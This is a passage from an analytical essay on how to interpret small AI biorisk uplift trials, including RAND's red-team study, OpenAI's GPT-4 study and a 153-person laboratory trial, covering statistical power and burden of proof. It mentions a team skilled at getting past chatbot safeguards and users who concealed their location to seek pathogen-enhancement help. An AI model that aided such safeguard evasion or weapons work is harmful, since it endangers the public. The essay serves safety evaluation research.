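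The extra precision comes from assuming that AI's effect on one laboratory task is informative about its effect on another. The estimate moved from below 1 to above 1 largely because people with AI did better on other tasks, particularly cell culture. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, though they report that several alternative models gave similar pooled results. The analysis would be more convincing if they had specified the model beforehand.

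### The case for small trials, and its limits

The usual defense of a small trial is the cost of a larger one. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that a well-powered uplift study costs millions of dollars, while developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands. Running an existing benchmark on a new model costs a fraction of that. Trials offer no such saving because each new model requires a new group of participants, as one practitioner told Paskov and colleagues. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* adds that ethics review, experiments and interpretation could take weeks to months, and that staff have to watch participants directly while they work.

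That paper also gives a scientific reason for small studies. If the aim is to describe how people and models work together, the usual rules about statistical power apply less strictly, and close observation of ten people may reveal problems that an average score across 200 would hide. According to the paper, a larger study would still probably capture more of the important interactions.

The cost argument is strong for laboratory work but weaker for written plans. Three arms of 130 people working for two eight-hour days would take about 6,200 hours of participants' time, while the laboratory trial used more than 22,000. Even with 310 people per arm, the written trial would need about two-thirds as many hours as the laboratory trial. Specialist grading and security for sensitive plans would add to the cost, and vetting hundreds of people to use a model without safeguards may be the hardest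 part. A large AI company could probably afford such a trial occasionally, though not for every release. Ho and Berg suggest running expensive laboratory studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months. That approach would also suit large written trials.

Small trials work well when the result is far from the bar. On the virology protocol, at least 10 of the 12 people using Mythos Preview made four or more critical failures, so another hundred participants would have been very unlikely to bring the average number of failures below the bar of 1.8. A developer can therefore start with a small trial and recruit more people only if the interval includes the bar, as long as it sets the stopping rule in advance. Otherwise it could keep adding participants until it got the result it wanted.

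Small samples are a weakness when the result is close to the threshold or depends on a few people's opinions. The outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 asked Anthropic to recruit more experts if such tests were to remain this important.

A small trial is still useful if the developer says what it cannot show. Anthropic did this for its eight-person laboratory pilot when it reported the sample size and wrote that the study was not strong evidence either way. It could have done the same for the acquisition trial before recruiting anyone. With nine people per arm and a control average of 25%, the measured ratio would have had to be below about 1.9 to show that a model was clearly under the 2.8 bar if the standard deviation was 13 points, and below about 1.5 if it was 20 points. A ratio of 2.0 would have been inconclusive in either case, though most readers would take it as comfortably within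 the acceptable range.

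## What a trial without a significant result can rule out

A finding of "no statistically significant difference" does not show that there is no difference, though readers often take it that way. This mistake appears in the titles of two forum posts about early studies of large language models (LLMs) and biological weapons, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* and *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*.

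A high p-value means only that the data fit the assumption that the model makes no difference. The same data may fit a large benefit about as well, particularly if the trial was small.

A trial's confidence interval shows which gains the trial can rule out. Suppose two trials each measure an average gain of zero, one with an interval from −2 to 2 points and the other with an interval from −25 to 25. Neither gain would be statistically significant, but only the first trial rules out a gain of 10 points. A developer that wants to rule out a capability should therefore compare the upper end of the interval with the smallest gain that would be dangerous.

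### RAND's red-team study

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had researchers from RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific play would-be attackers. Each of the twelve three-person teams received one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot that RAND calls LLM A, and one had the internet and a second chatbot, LLM B. Both chatbots kept their safeguards. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan.

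Eight specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), with four judging the biology and four the operations. RAND combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, so a plan had to score well on both to get a high combined score. Plans written with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and plans written without one averaged 3.52, with a p-value of 0.64. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the chatbots of summer 2023 could not assist with planning a biological attack.

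The study published every team's score but no confidence interval. The scores imply a 95% interval for the difference of about −1.2 to 0.8 points. The study therefore rules out an average improvement of more than 0.8 points, which is slightly less than one step on the scale. One step separates a plan with "significant flaws" from one with "multiple flaws". Only four teams used LLM A, so the interval for that model, which the company behind it would need to rely on, is much wider, from about −1.8 to 2.0 points.

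According to RAND, the sample was large enough to detect a change of about 1.0 point. A measured difference of roughly that size would be significant, but a true difference of 1.0 would produce a significant result only about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be about 1.4 points. RAND also estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large, but its own figures suggest about 16 times. The measured difference was 0.49 standard errors and would need to be about 1.96 to be significant. The standard error would therefore have to be a quarter of its size, which takes 16 times the sample.

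Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that the same differences could have been significant with many more participants. In RAND's case, the significant result would have been that chatbots made the plans worse. A larger trial might well have measured a different gap, though, possibly in the other direction.

Differences between teams caused much of the imprecision. RAND added three teams to one scenario, and two of them used LLM B, as one of the original teams had. The three teams that used LLM B in that scenario scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. The lowest-scoring team had operational experience but knew little about biology or AI. The highest-scoring team was skilled at getting past chatbots' safeguards, but RAND attributed its success mostly to careful reading of academic papers. That team also started late, and its plan did not go through the formal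 discussion among graders, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

The study gives stronger evidence about the quality of the plans than about uplift. No plan reached the satisfactory range, which begins at 7, and the interval for the average score of plans written with a chatbot runs from about 2.5 to 4.1. These teams, using 2023 chatbots with safeguards, did not come close to a workable plan. However, RAND acknowledged that participants' lack of expertise or an unrealistic study design could have produced the same null result even if the models were dangerous. It wrote that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Walsh quotes a stronger statement from RAND, that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack, and calls it a possible overstatement because the study tested only planning.

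### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

The study in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had 100 participants, who worked alone. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of the biologists and half of the students to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet, which made four groups of 25. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students with GPT-4 used the ordinary version.

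Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, which covered the stages of creating a biological threat from the first idea to release. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody would learn how to make any one weapon. Graders, who did not know which participants had GPT-4, scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long participants took and how difficult they found each task.

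| Measure | Experts with GPT-4, compared with internet only | Students with GPT-4, compared with internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (1–10) | 0.88 higher | 0.25 higher |
| Completeness (1–10) | 0.82 higher | 0.41 higher |
| Innovation (1–10) | No trend; low scores throughout | No trend; low scores throughout |
| Time taken | No evidence of a saving | No evidence of a saving |
| Self-rated difficulty (1–10) | No significant difference | No significant difference |

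OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" and said that none of the differences was statistically significant. But it wrote in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that difference. Most of the disagreement about the study is over this footnote.

#### The correction for multiple comparisons

OpenAI compared the arms on five measures for each of five tasks in two groups of participants, which makes 50 tests. If GPT-4 made no difference, each test would still have a 5% chance of a significant result. For *m* independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^*m*, which is 40% for 10 tests and 92% for 50.

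The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, prevents this by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a p-value would have to be below 0.001 to be significant. OpenAI does not state the number it divided by. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. A test with 80% power at the 5% level has about 47% power after a correction for 10 tests, and 27% after a correction for 50.

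Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction. He wrote that researchers need it when they search through many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI's study had one obvious question, whether access to the model makes people more accurate, and the single obvious test gave a significant result. He added that nobody can prove a null hypothesis, that 25 people per group is a small sample, and that a larger one would probably have settled the matter.

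Marcus is right about the main question. Corrected tests for each task can show where GPT-4 helps, but they are a poor way to find out whether it helps overall. Still, OpenAI cites no public record that it chose total accuracy as its main measure before seeing the results. If total accuracy drew attention only afterwards, some correction would be fair. It is hard to tell whether the result would still be significant after a mild correction, because OpenAI doesn't publish the uncorrected p-value in its main account or specify whether the footnote is about the experts, the students or both.

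Two of Marcus's supporting arguments are weaker. He noted that on all five tasks, more experts in the GPT-4 group than in the group without it scored at least 8 out of 10, and compared this to getting tails on five coin flips in a row, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few stronger experts, it could have done better on every task for that reason alone.

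Marcus also pointed to one task on which 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with 1 of 25 without it. The ratio is 4, but its 95% interval is about 0.5 to 33. Because he picked this comparison out of ten after seeing the results, it also needs a correction for multiple comparisons. He was right to ask for a larger study of experts with one pre-registered test as the next step.

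If the footnote is about the experts, it also limits how large the effect could be. A one-sided test at the 5% level is significant only when the lower end of the 90% interval is above zero. The interval is centered on 0.88, so its upper end must be below 1.76. GPT-4 would then have raised the experts' average accuracy by between 0 and 1.76 points out of 10. OpenAI admitted that it did not know how large an increase would be dangerous.

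The smaller gain among students is hard to interpret. They may have benefited less because they knew less biology, or because their version of GPT-4 refused some requests. OpenAI found signs of refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'.

OpenAI said it limited its study to 100 people because of cost, time and information hazards. Every participant learns something about creating biological threats, so enlarging or repeating a study that uses written attack-planning tasks exposes more people to hazardous information. Harmless stand-in tasks largely avoid this risk.

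### The laboratory trial of 153 beginners

The research organization Active Site ran the eight-week laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. Participants worked on five harmless tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

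Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The researchers included everyone they randomized and counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not having finished. The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The one-sided p-value of 0.759 is the probability that the AI arm would do at least this well if AI made no difference.

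The trial rules out very little on the ratio scale, since AI might have cut the completion rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. The result is much more informative in percentage points, where the interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9. The mid-2025 models are therefore unlikely to have enabled more than about 7 extra people in every 100 to finish within eight weeks.

#### Why the trial had so little power

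*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* explains how the researchers chose the sample size. From pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the treatment arm would complete the core tasks. They wanted a 90% chance of detecting that gap with a one-sided test at the 5% level. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

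n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The first two numbers come from the 5% level and the 90% power. With the assumed rates, the formula gives 8.57 × 0.393 / 0.0467, or about 72. A slightly more careful version, which sets the significance cutoff using the average of the two rates, gives the researchers' figure of 75.

The researchers recruited enough people, but far fewer finished than they had expected. Subject-matter experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey had also guessed too high, predicting that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it.

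When few people succeed, even a large relative improvement produces a small gap between the arms. Doubling the odds of success would raise the control arm's 6.6% completion rate to only 12.3%, a gain of less than 6 percentage points. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of nearly 22. They calculated that it had about 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds but about 36% power to detect a doubling, so it would have missed a real doubling nearly two times in three. Detecting a doubling with the 90% power they originally wanted would take about 440 people per arm.

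The trial does count against the 22-point gain that the researchers assumed when planning it, since that figure is far outside the interval. They had expected success to be fairly common without AI and more than twice as common with it, but it was rare in both cases.

#### Planned and unplanned analyses

The researchers pre-registered the trial and later registered a detailed statistical plan, before unblinding, when the analysts learned who had AI. In that plan they replaced the original significance test with one that works better for small counts. After the trial ended, they also lowered the pass mark for virus production because participants had received too little material to reach the original mark. They made both changes before unblinding, so they could not have chosen them to favor one arm.

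| Analysis | Result (95% interval) | p-value | When planned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core tasks completed | Ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 | Before the trial |
| Cell culture, everyone randomized | Ratio 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 | Before unblinding |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | Ratio 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) | 0.025 | Before unblinding, as supporting evidence |
| DNA assembly | Ratio 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 | Before unblinding |
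| Virus production | Ratio 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 | Before unblinding |
| RNA measurement | Ratio 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 | Before unblinding |
| Time to succeed at cell culture | About 6 days sooner with AI | 0.02 | Before unblinding, as exploratory |
| A "typical" task, all tasks pooled | Ratio 1.42 (credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) | None | After the results |
| Progress through individual steps | AI arm ahead at 21 of 22 steps | None | Exploratory; not among the planned analyses listed |

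The best evidence that AI helped comes from cell culture. Among everyone randomized, 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control arm. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. The first comparison narrowly misses the conventional 0.05 cutoff and the second passes it, but the ratios of 1.25 and 1.28 are almost the same, so counting only the second as evidence that AI helped would give the cutoff too much weight.

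The comparison of everyone randomized is more reliable. People who keep attending may differ from people who stop, and AI may affect who stops, so excluding those who stop can undo the balance that randomization created. In this trial the resulting bias was probably small, because similar numbers of people were excluded from each arm (12 and 13).

The researchers did not correct for testing four tasks separately, reasoning that each measures a distinct skill. Dividing the 0.05 significance threshold by four would lower it to 0.0125, and neither of the two p-values for success at cell culture is that low. The researchers write in their discussion that AI "did improve cell culture performance", which slightly overstates the evidence. A modest benefit is still the most likely explanation, since people with AI also succeeded sooner and needed fewer attempts. But those results come from the same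 people doing the same task, so they are not independent confirmation.

The step-by-step analysis suggests that AI helped people start tasks and make progress even when they did not finish. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a short summary of the trial, describes a "positive trend". That is a fair description of the results for individual steps, but the main outcome slightly favored the group without AI. The researchers also pre-registered one intermediate milestone for each task. People with AI reached it more often on three of the four tasks that followed pipetting practice, but none of those differences was significant.

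People can reach an early step without doing it well. In the DNA task, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control arm, but they requested the correct materials at a similar rate. The models often gave them the wrong sequences and reagents.

#### Two intervals that end at 2.62

Two of the trial's intervals happen to have the same upper end. The confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is for completing all three core tasks, which nine people did. The estimate is below 1, and the interval extends to 2.62 only because nine successes give so little information.

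The researchers pooled all five tasks in a hierarchical model they built after seeing the results. For a hypothetical new task of the same general kind, the model's estimate of the ratio is 1.42, with a credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

The credible interval, unlike a confidence interval, can be read as a probability, so a reader who accepts the model and its priors can say there is a 2.5% chance that the ratio is above 2.62. Accepting the model means accepting that five tasks are enough to show how much AI's effect varies between tasks. Recruiting more people would narrow the credible interval less than the confidence interval, because part of the credible interval's width comes from having only five tasks.

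The researchers conclude that average uplift per task is "likely modest" and that the upper bound of their credible interval excludes effects above 2.6. The pre-registered result of 2.62 is also correct, but it is the answer to a different question.

### Setting out to show that uplift is small

Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is small. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They may claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within the margin on both sides of "no difference". A non-inferiority test uses only one side. In medicine, it can show that a cheaper drug is not worse than the standard one by more than the margin. In an uplift trial, it would show that a model does not help by more than the margin, however far the interval extends in the other direction.

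This reverses the usual starting assumption. The test assumes that uplift is at least as large as the margin, and the developer has to produce data that would be unlikely if that were true. A small, noisy trial has a wide confidence interval, so it normally fails the test. In an ordinary significance test, the same trial would normally show "no significant uplift", which readers can easily mistake for evidence that uplift is small.

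None of the three studies reports a margin chosen in advance. In hindsight, RAND's trial would have passed with a margin of 1 point but not 0.5, and the laboratory trial would have passed with a margin set at a ratio of 3 but not 2. These results prove nothing, because anyone can find a margin that a finished trial satisfies.

The table shows how many people per arm a laboratory trial would need for an 80% chance that its whole 95% interval lies below the margin. One column uses the control-arm completion rate the researchers expected, and the other uses the rate they observed.

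| Margin (uplift ratio) | True ratio, if AI has this effect | Control arm completes 18.8% | Control arm completes 6.6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8 | 1.0 | 64 | 210 |
| 2.8 | 1.42 | 120 | 410 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 140 | 460 |
| 2.0 | 1.42 | 470 | 1,600 |

If the tasks had been as easy as the researchers expected and AI had made no difference, their roughly 75 people per arm would probably have been enough to rule out a ratio of 2.8. With the completion rate they found, they would have needed nearly three times as many. An easier task would reduce the number needed, as long as most of the control arm still could not finish it. RAND's design would need about 80 teams, or 240 people, to rule out an improvement of half a point if chatbots made no difference.

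The margin has to come from a judgment about danger, such as how many additional capable attackers would be too many, and not from statistics. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it did not yet know what level of increased access to information would be dangerous. Until that level is specified, no trial can show that uplift is below it.

### "The upper bound is 2.6 and the bar is 2.8"

The laboratory trial's upper bound of 2.62 is below the uplift ratio of 2.8 that Anthropic used in 2025 as its bar for acceptable risk, but this does not show that the models posed acceptable risk by that standard. Anthropic applied its ratio to scores for written plans to acquire a weapon, with partial credit, while the trial's ratio compares how many people completed harmless laboratory tasks. The researchers also supplied the laboratory, left out acquiring materials, and split the work into separate tasks that participants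 did not have to join into one project.

The pooled figure is also a ratio for one task, while a real project involves many. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 1.42³, or about 2.9. The trial shows no such compounding, since the same model's estimate of the ratio for the core sequence was only 1.32. But a limit on the ratio for the average task does not set the same limit for a whole project. Even within the trial, the intervals for two individual tasks extend well past 2.8.

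There is also no special reason to stop at 95%. The 99% confidence interval for the core tasks reaches a ratio of about 4, so a company that wanted 99% confidence before removing safeguards would not find the result reassuring.

The models differ as well, because the trial's result covers a mix of three companies' products and those companies have since released much stronger models. The researchers warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, and that added tools or more skilled users could change the results.

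The same mistake is possible with percentage points. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from GovAI, an AI policy research institute, estimates the risk if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and helped them plan attacks. The trial's upper limit, a gain of 6.9 points, does not rule out that 10-point increase, because the trial measured how many people completed simplified tasks with a harmless virus and did not test planning.

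Forecasters seem to make a similar distinction between uplift in a trial and danger in the world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the study found fivefold uplift. This is only their opinion, but it illustrates how much a ratio from a trial can differ from a ratio of real risk.

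### Who should have to prove what

OpenAI wrote in its 2024 study that, when evaluating model risk, missing a real danger is potentially much worse than raising a false alarm. Many people who distrust "no significant uplift" as a safety claim start from the same premise. The case for Anthropic's precautionary rule also rests on it.

The second premise is about how significance tests work. The 5% level limits how often researchers report an effect that does not exist, but not how often they miss a real one. The chance of missing a real effect depends on the sample size, the noise and the size of the effect. In the laboratory trial, the chance of a false positive was at most 5%, while the chance of missing a doubling of the odds was 64%.

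The usual rule therefore strictly limits the less harmful error but not the more harmful one. If the harms really are this unequal, a developer should have to show that uplift is below a margin before it relies on a trial to rule a capability out. The blog Planned Obsolescence raised a related objection to OpenAI's claim that its o1-preview model could not meaningfully help beginners make biological or chemical weapons. The blog argued that OpenAI's tests did not clearly establish this.

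An example with invented numbers shows how much the harm from each kind of error matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model doubles attackers' odds of success, and otherwise it makes no difference. Unnecessary safeguards do 1 unit of harm, while missing safeguards do either 20 or 100 units if the model is dangerous. The developer's trial has the same power as the laboratory trial, and the developer could also run the test at a looser 30% significance level.

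| Rule | False alarms if the model is harmless | Misses if the model is dangerous | Average cost if a miss costs 20 | Average cost if a miss costs 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add safeguards if the trial is significant at 5% | 5% | 64% | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| Add safeguards if it is significant at 30% | 30% | 22% | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Always add safeguards | 100% | 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Never add safeguards | 0% | 100% | 2.0 | 10.0 |

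The usual 5% rule does badly in both columns. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the looser test is the best of the four rules. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the developer does best to add safeguards whatever this trial finds, because the trial is too weak to change the decision.

The main reply is that false alarms also do harm. Filters that block dangerous biology questions also block some questions from people working on vaccines and diagnostics, and a developer that treats every inconclusive trial as a warning will impose those filters on one model after another. People may also stop taking warnings seriously if most of them are false. A standard of proof can also be too strict for anyone to meet. If AI has the modest effect that the pooled analysis suggests, a trial would need 3,200 people to rule out a doubling of success in the laboratory, and developers might replace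 the models being tested before the trial ended.

This reply is more persuasive against some precautions than others. A developer can loosen a filter within days if better evidence arrives, so weak evidence of danger is enough to justify one. Users lose much more if a developer withholds a model entirely, so the developer could reasonably ask for stronger evidence before doing that. Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so the developer should have to show beforehand that uplift is below the margin, even though that takes a much larger trial than finding no significant difference.

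## Whether trial tasks stand for the real danger

A developer could fix its margin in advance, recruit a thousand people and still learn little about danger if the trial used the wrong task. To get from a trial's result to a claim about attackers, the developer has to assume four things:

- The task includes a step that really does stop people from making a weapon.
- The participants resemble the people who might attack.
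- The steps that the trial leaves out would not change the answer.
- The help that participants got would also be available, and would work, outside the trial.

A trial can overstate or understate a model's danger if its tasks don't represent the real threat. A set of exam questions can make a fairly harmless model look dangerous, and a badly chosen laboratory task can make a dangerous one look safe.

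### Large gains at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports some of the clearest evidence of uplift so far, from a computer-based trial of February 2026 with 57 beginners and eight sets of tasks. Ten people, mostly from non-technical fields, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one long coding or design task, with or without AI. Time limits ranged from 1.5 hours for many of the questions to 13 hours for the long virology exercise.

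The researchers write that people with AI were 4.16 times "more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are odds ratios. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, an uplift ratio of about 3.5, which is still large. People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets, all except the long virology exercise.

| Task set | Beginners without AI | Beginners with AI | Experts without AI |
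| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Working with human pathogens | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| Molecular biology methods | Not stated in the text | 0.253 | 0.325 |
| Designing DNA fragments (coding) | 0.167 | 0.778 | Not tested |

Scores are low on the first three sets partly because each question has several correct statements and people had to find all of them. Beginners with AI outscored the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the beginners had up to 90 minutes on the three sets in the table. The experts also worked without AI, so the comparison does not show that beginners with AI can match experts who have it too.

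The same ten people answered the questions in six of the eight sets. Each of them worked both with and without AI, so their ability largely cancels out of the comparison, but ten people is a small sample to generalize from. A few participants found some of the questions posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting answers early on one set.

It is harder to tell whether these questions represent something that stops attackers. The researchers argue that AI may be lowering one of the main historical barriers to biological weapons, specialized expertise, but they call the step from digital tasks to a physical laboratory an urgent open question. Their confidence data suggest one reason for caution, which is that when people with AI reported being 100% confident, their average score was only about 0.45. An error that loses one mark on a test could waste weeks of work in a laboratory.

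### A pilot with ten people

The Los Alamos pilot tested practical work directly. Ten laboratory employees, five of them with access to OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Most of the difference between the groups appeared on the second day, which three of the five people with AI completed, compared with one of the four remaining people without it. Everyone who completed that day also finished the task, so the AI group led by three first-attempt completions to one. If AI made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group a lead at least that large about one time in four.

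The counts after a second attempt are less reliable. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* gives three completions in the control arm but describes only two, one on each attempt. If two is correct, the gap between the arms did not shrink after the second attempt. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so the completion rates do not show what beginners could do alone.

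The Los Alamos researchers prefer close observation to significance tests because they think that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and that the outcome is too hard to measure. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could process video and audio, for example, they noticed that it kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. They also recommend dividing a task into segments and having every participant attempt each one, even after failing an earlier one, so researchers can see where people fail.

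Variation between people is normally a reason to recruit more of them, and a developer cannot measure how large the uplift is by watching ten people closely. But the researchers are right that a completion rate doesn't show why people failed, which matters when a developer wants to apply the result to a newer model.

They also identify a conflict in choosing a task, which should be representative of what an attacker would do but hard enough that almost nobody in the control arm can finish it. Finding a task that meets both requirements would take a lot of piloting, so they suggest making a representative task harder with obstacles such as a shorter time limit or mislabeled samples. This would leave more room for uplift to appear, but the trial would then partly measure how well AI helps with obstacles that the researchers invented.

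### What the laboratory trial's transcripts showed

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which examined why AI had not helped more in the eight-week laboratory trial. They reconstructed participants' timelines from the trial's records and read their conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Participants in that task had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before starting lab work. Those choices require no manual skill, so the researchers expected AI to be particularly useful here.

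Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, the original trial counted 56 as having requested the right ones. But many of those people had asked for several pieces, only some of which were correct.

Rodriguez and colleagues went through the participants' laboratory notebooks and recorded which pieces each person had used in the last attempt.

| What happened to the 77 people with AI on the DNA task | People |
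| --- | --- |
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method, but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

In the original count, 12 of the 56 people with the right materials succeeded (21%), which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. In the new count, 12 of 29 succeeded (41%), and more people went wrong in choosing the pieces or method (31) than in the later laboratory work (17).

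The transcripts showed that the models had often given incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, and that they handle badly written questions much better than the mid-2025 models did. Beginners often write such questions, so better handling of them could matter as much as greater knowledge of biology.

If better advice had led all 60 people to the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. The task's uplift ratio would have risen from 0.85 to about 1.8. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The published counts cover only the AI arm, so they do not show whether people with the internet alone chose wrongly as often.

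The null result still fairly describes what these beginners achieved with mid-2025 models. But it is now much weaker evidence that a lack of laboratory skill would hold beginners back no matter how good the models became. Finishing the core sequence also required growing cells and producing a virus, so only a new trial could show how much more the 2026 models help.

### How strong a barrier is hands-on knowledge?

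Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to write down or teach, such as a practiced hand movement or a sense that an experiment is going wrong. Those who consider it a strong barrier point out that written instructions omit much of it. The Connected Ideas Project's commentary on the laboratory trial calls the results "humbling" and mentions sterile technique, timing, and published protocols that depend on unwritten steps.

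SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak replied to this view in October 2026 in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that “tacit knowledge” combines skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole protocol and recognize common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but maintain that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills.

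As evidence that many people can learn those skills, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual biological engineering competition. Most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory, which a lone attacker might not have. The argument depends more on the claim about the simplest route, which outsiders can hardly check because the supporting details would be an information hazard.

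The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the 76 people in the control arm learned to grow cells within eight weeks using only the internet, which fits SecureBio's estimate for basic skills. But only 5 of the 76 completed all three core tasks. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which suggests that seeing a technique matters, but also that anyone can see it for free.

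The trial also gives little support to the idea that AI helps with knowledge but not with practical work. Its best evidence of uplift came from growing cells, a hands-on task, while the AI arm did slightly worse than the control arm at assembling DNA. Active Site saw signs that the models had helped with tasks involving tacit knowledge. But the results for individual tasks are too imprecise to establish a pattern.

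Expert judgment still seems difficult for AI as well. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and asked each agent what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria were based on what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but equally sensible choice. Even so, the result suggests that a beginner could not yet reliably get expert judgment from these models.

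### Beginners and trained people

Nearly all of this evidence concerns beginners, who may not be the people most able to use a model for harm. Someone with training knows what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so a model may become dangerous when trained people use it well before it helps a beginner finish anything. In that case, a developer that waited for a positive result from a beginner trial would add safeguards too late. Past attacks support this concern. People with graduate degrees led the biological program of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and a senior biodefense researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

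The case for studying beginners is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill on a massive scale if able to. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people, but the expected number among its 200,000 biology PhDs would be 0.2. Beginners would then account for more successful attacks unless a PhD made success more than about 1,500 times as likely. That is quite possible if a beginner's chance of success is close to zero, so the size of each group is not enough to determine which matters more.

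Direct evidence about would-be attackers is scarce. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, notes that Anthropic had disclosed five cases of users who concealed their country and sought Claude's help to enhance pathogens or toxins. Enhancing a pathogen seems like the aim of someone with some training, but five cases detected by one company are weak evidence about attackers in general.

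Evidence about uplift for trained people is also thin. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more accuracy from GPT-4 than students did, but the students used a version that refused some requests. In a 2026 pre-release assessment of OpenAI models, SecureBio concluded that the models' potential to help expert actors with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". SecureBio based this judgment on tests of the models and did not measure what experts achieved with them.

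Experts are harder to study because they vary in experience. A researcher three years past a PhD and a professor with 20 years in virology both count as experts, so a small trial could easily end up with more of the professors in one arm. Comparing each expert's work with and without AI reduces this problem, and having half the experts use AI first keeps practice from favoring either condition.

Which group to recruit depends on the threshold. The laboratory trial's participants, mostly undergraduates, were reasonably close to the people described in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold but a poor match for the well-funded teams described in CB-2.

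### Steps outside the trial

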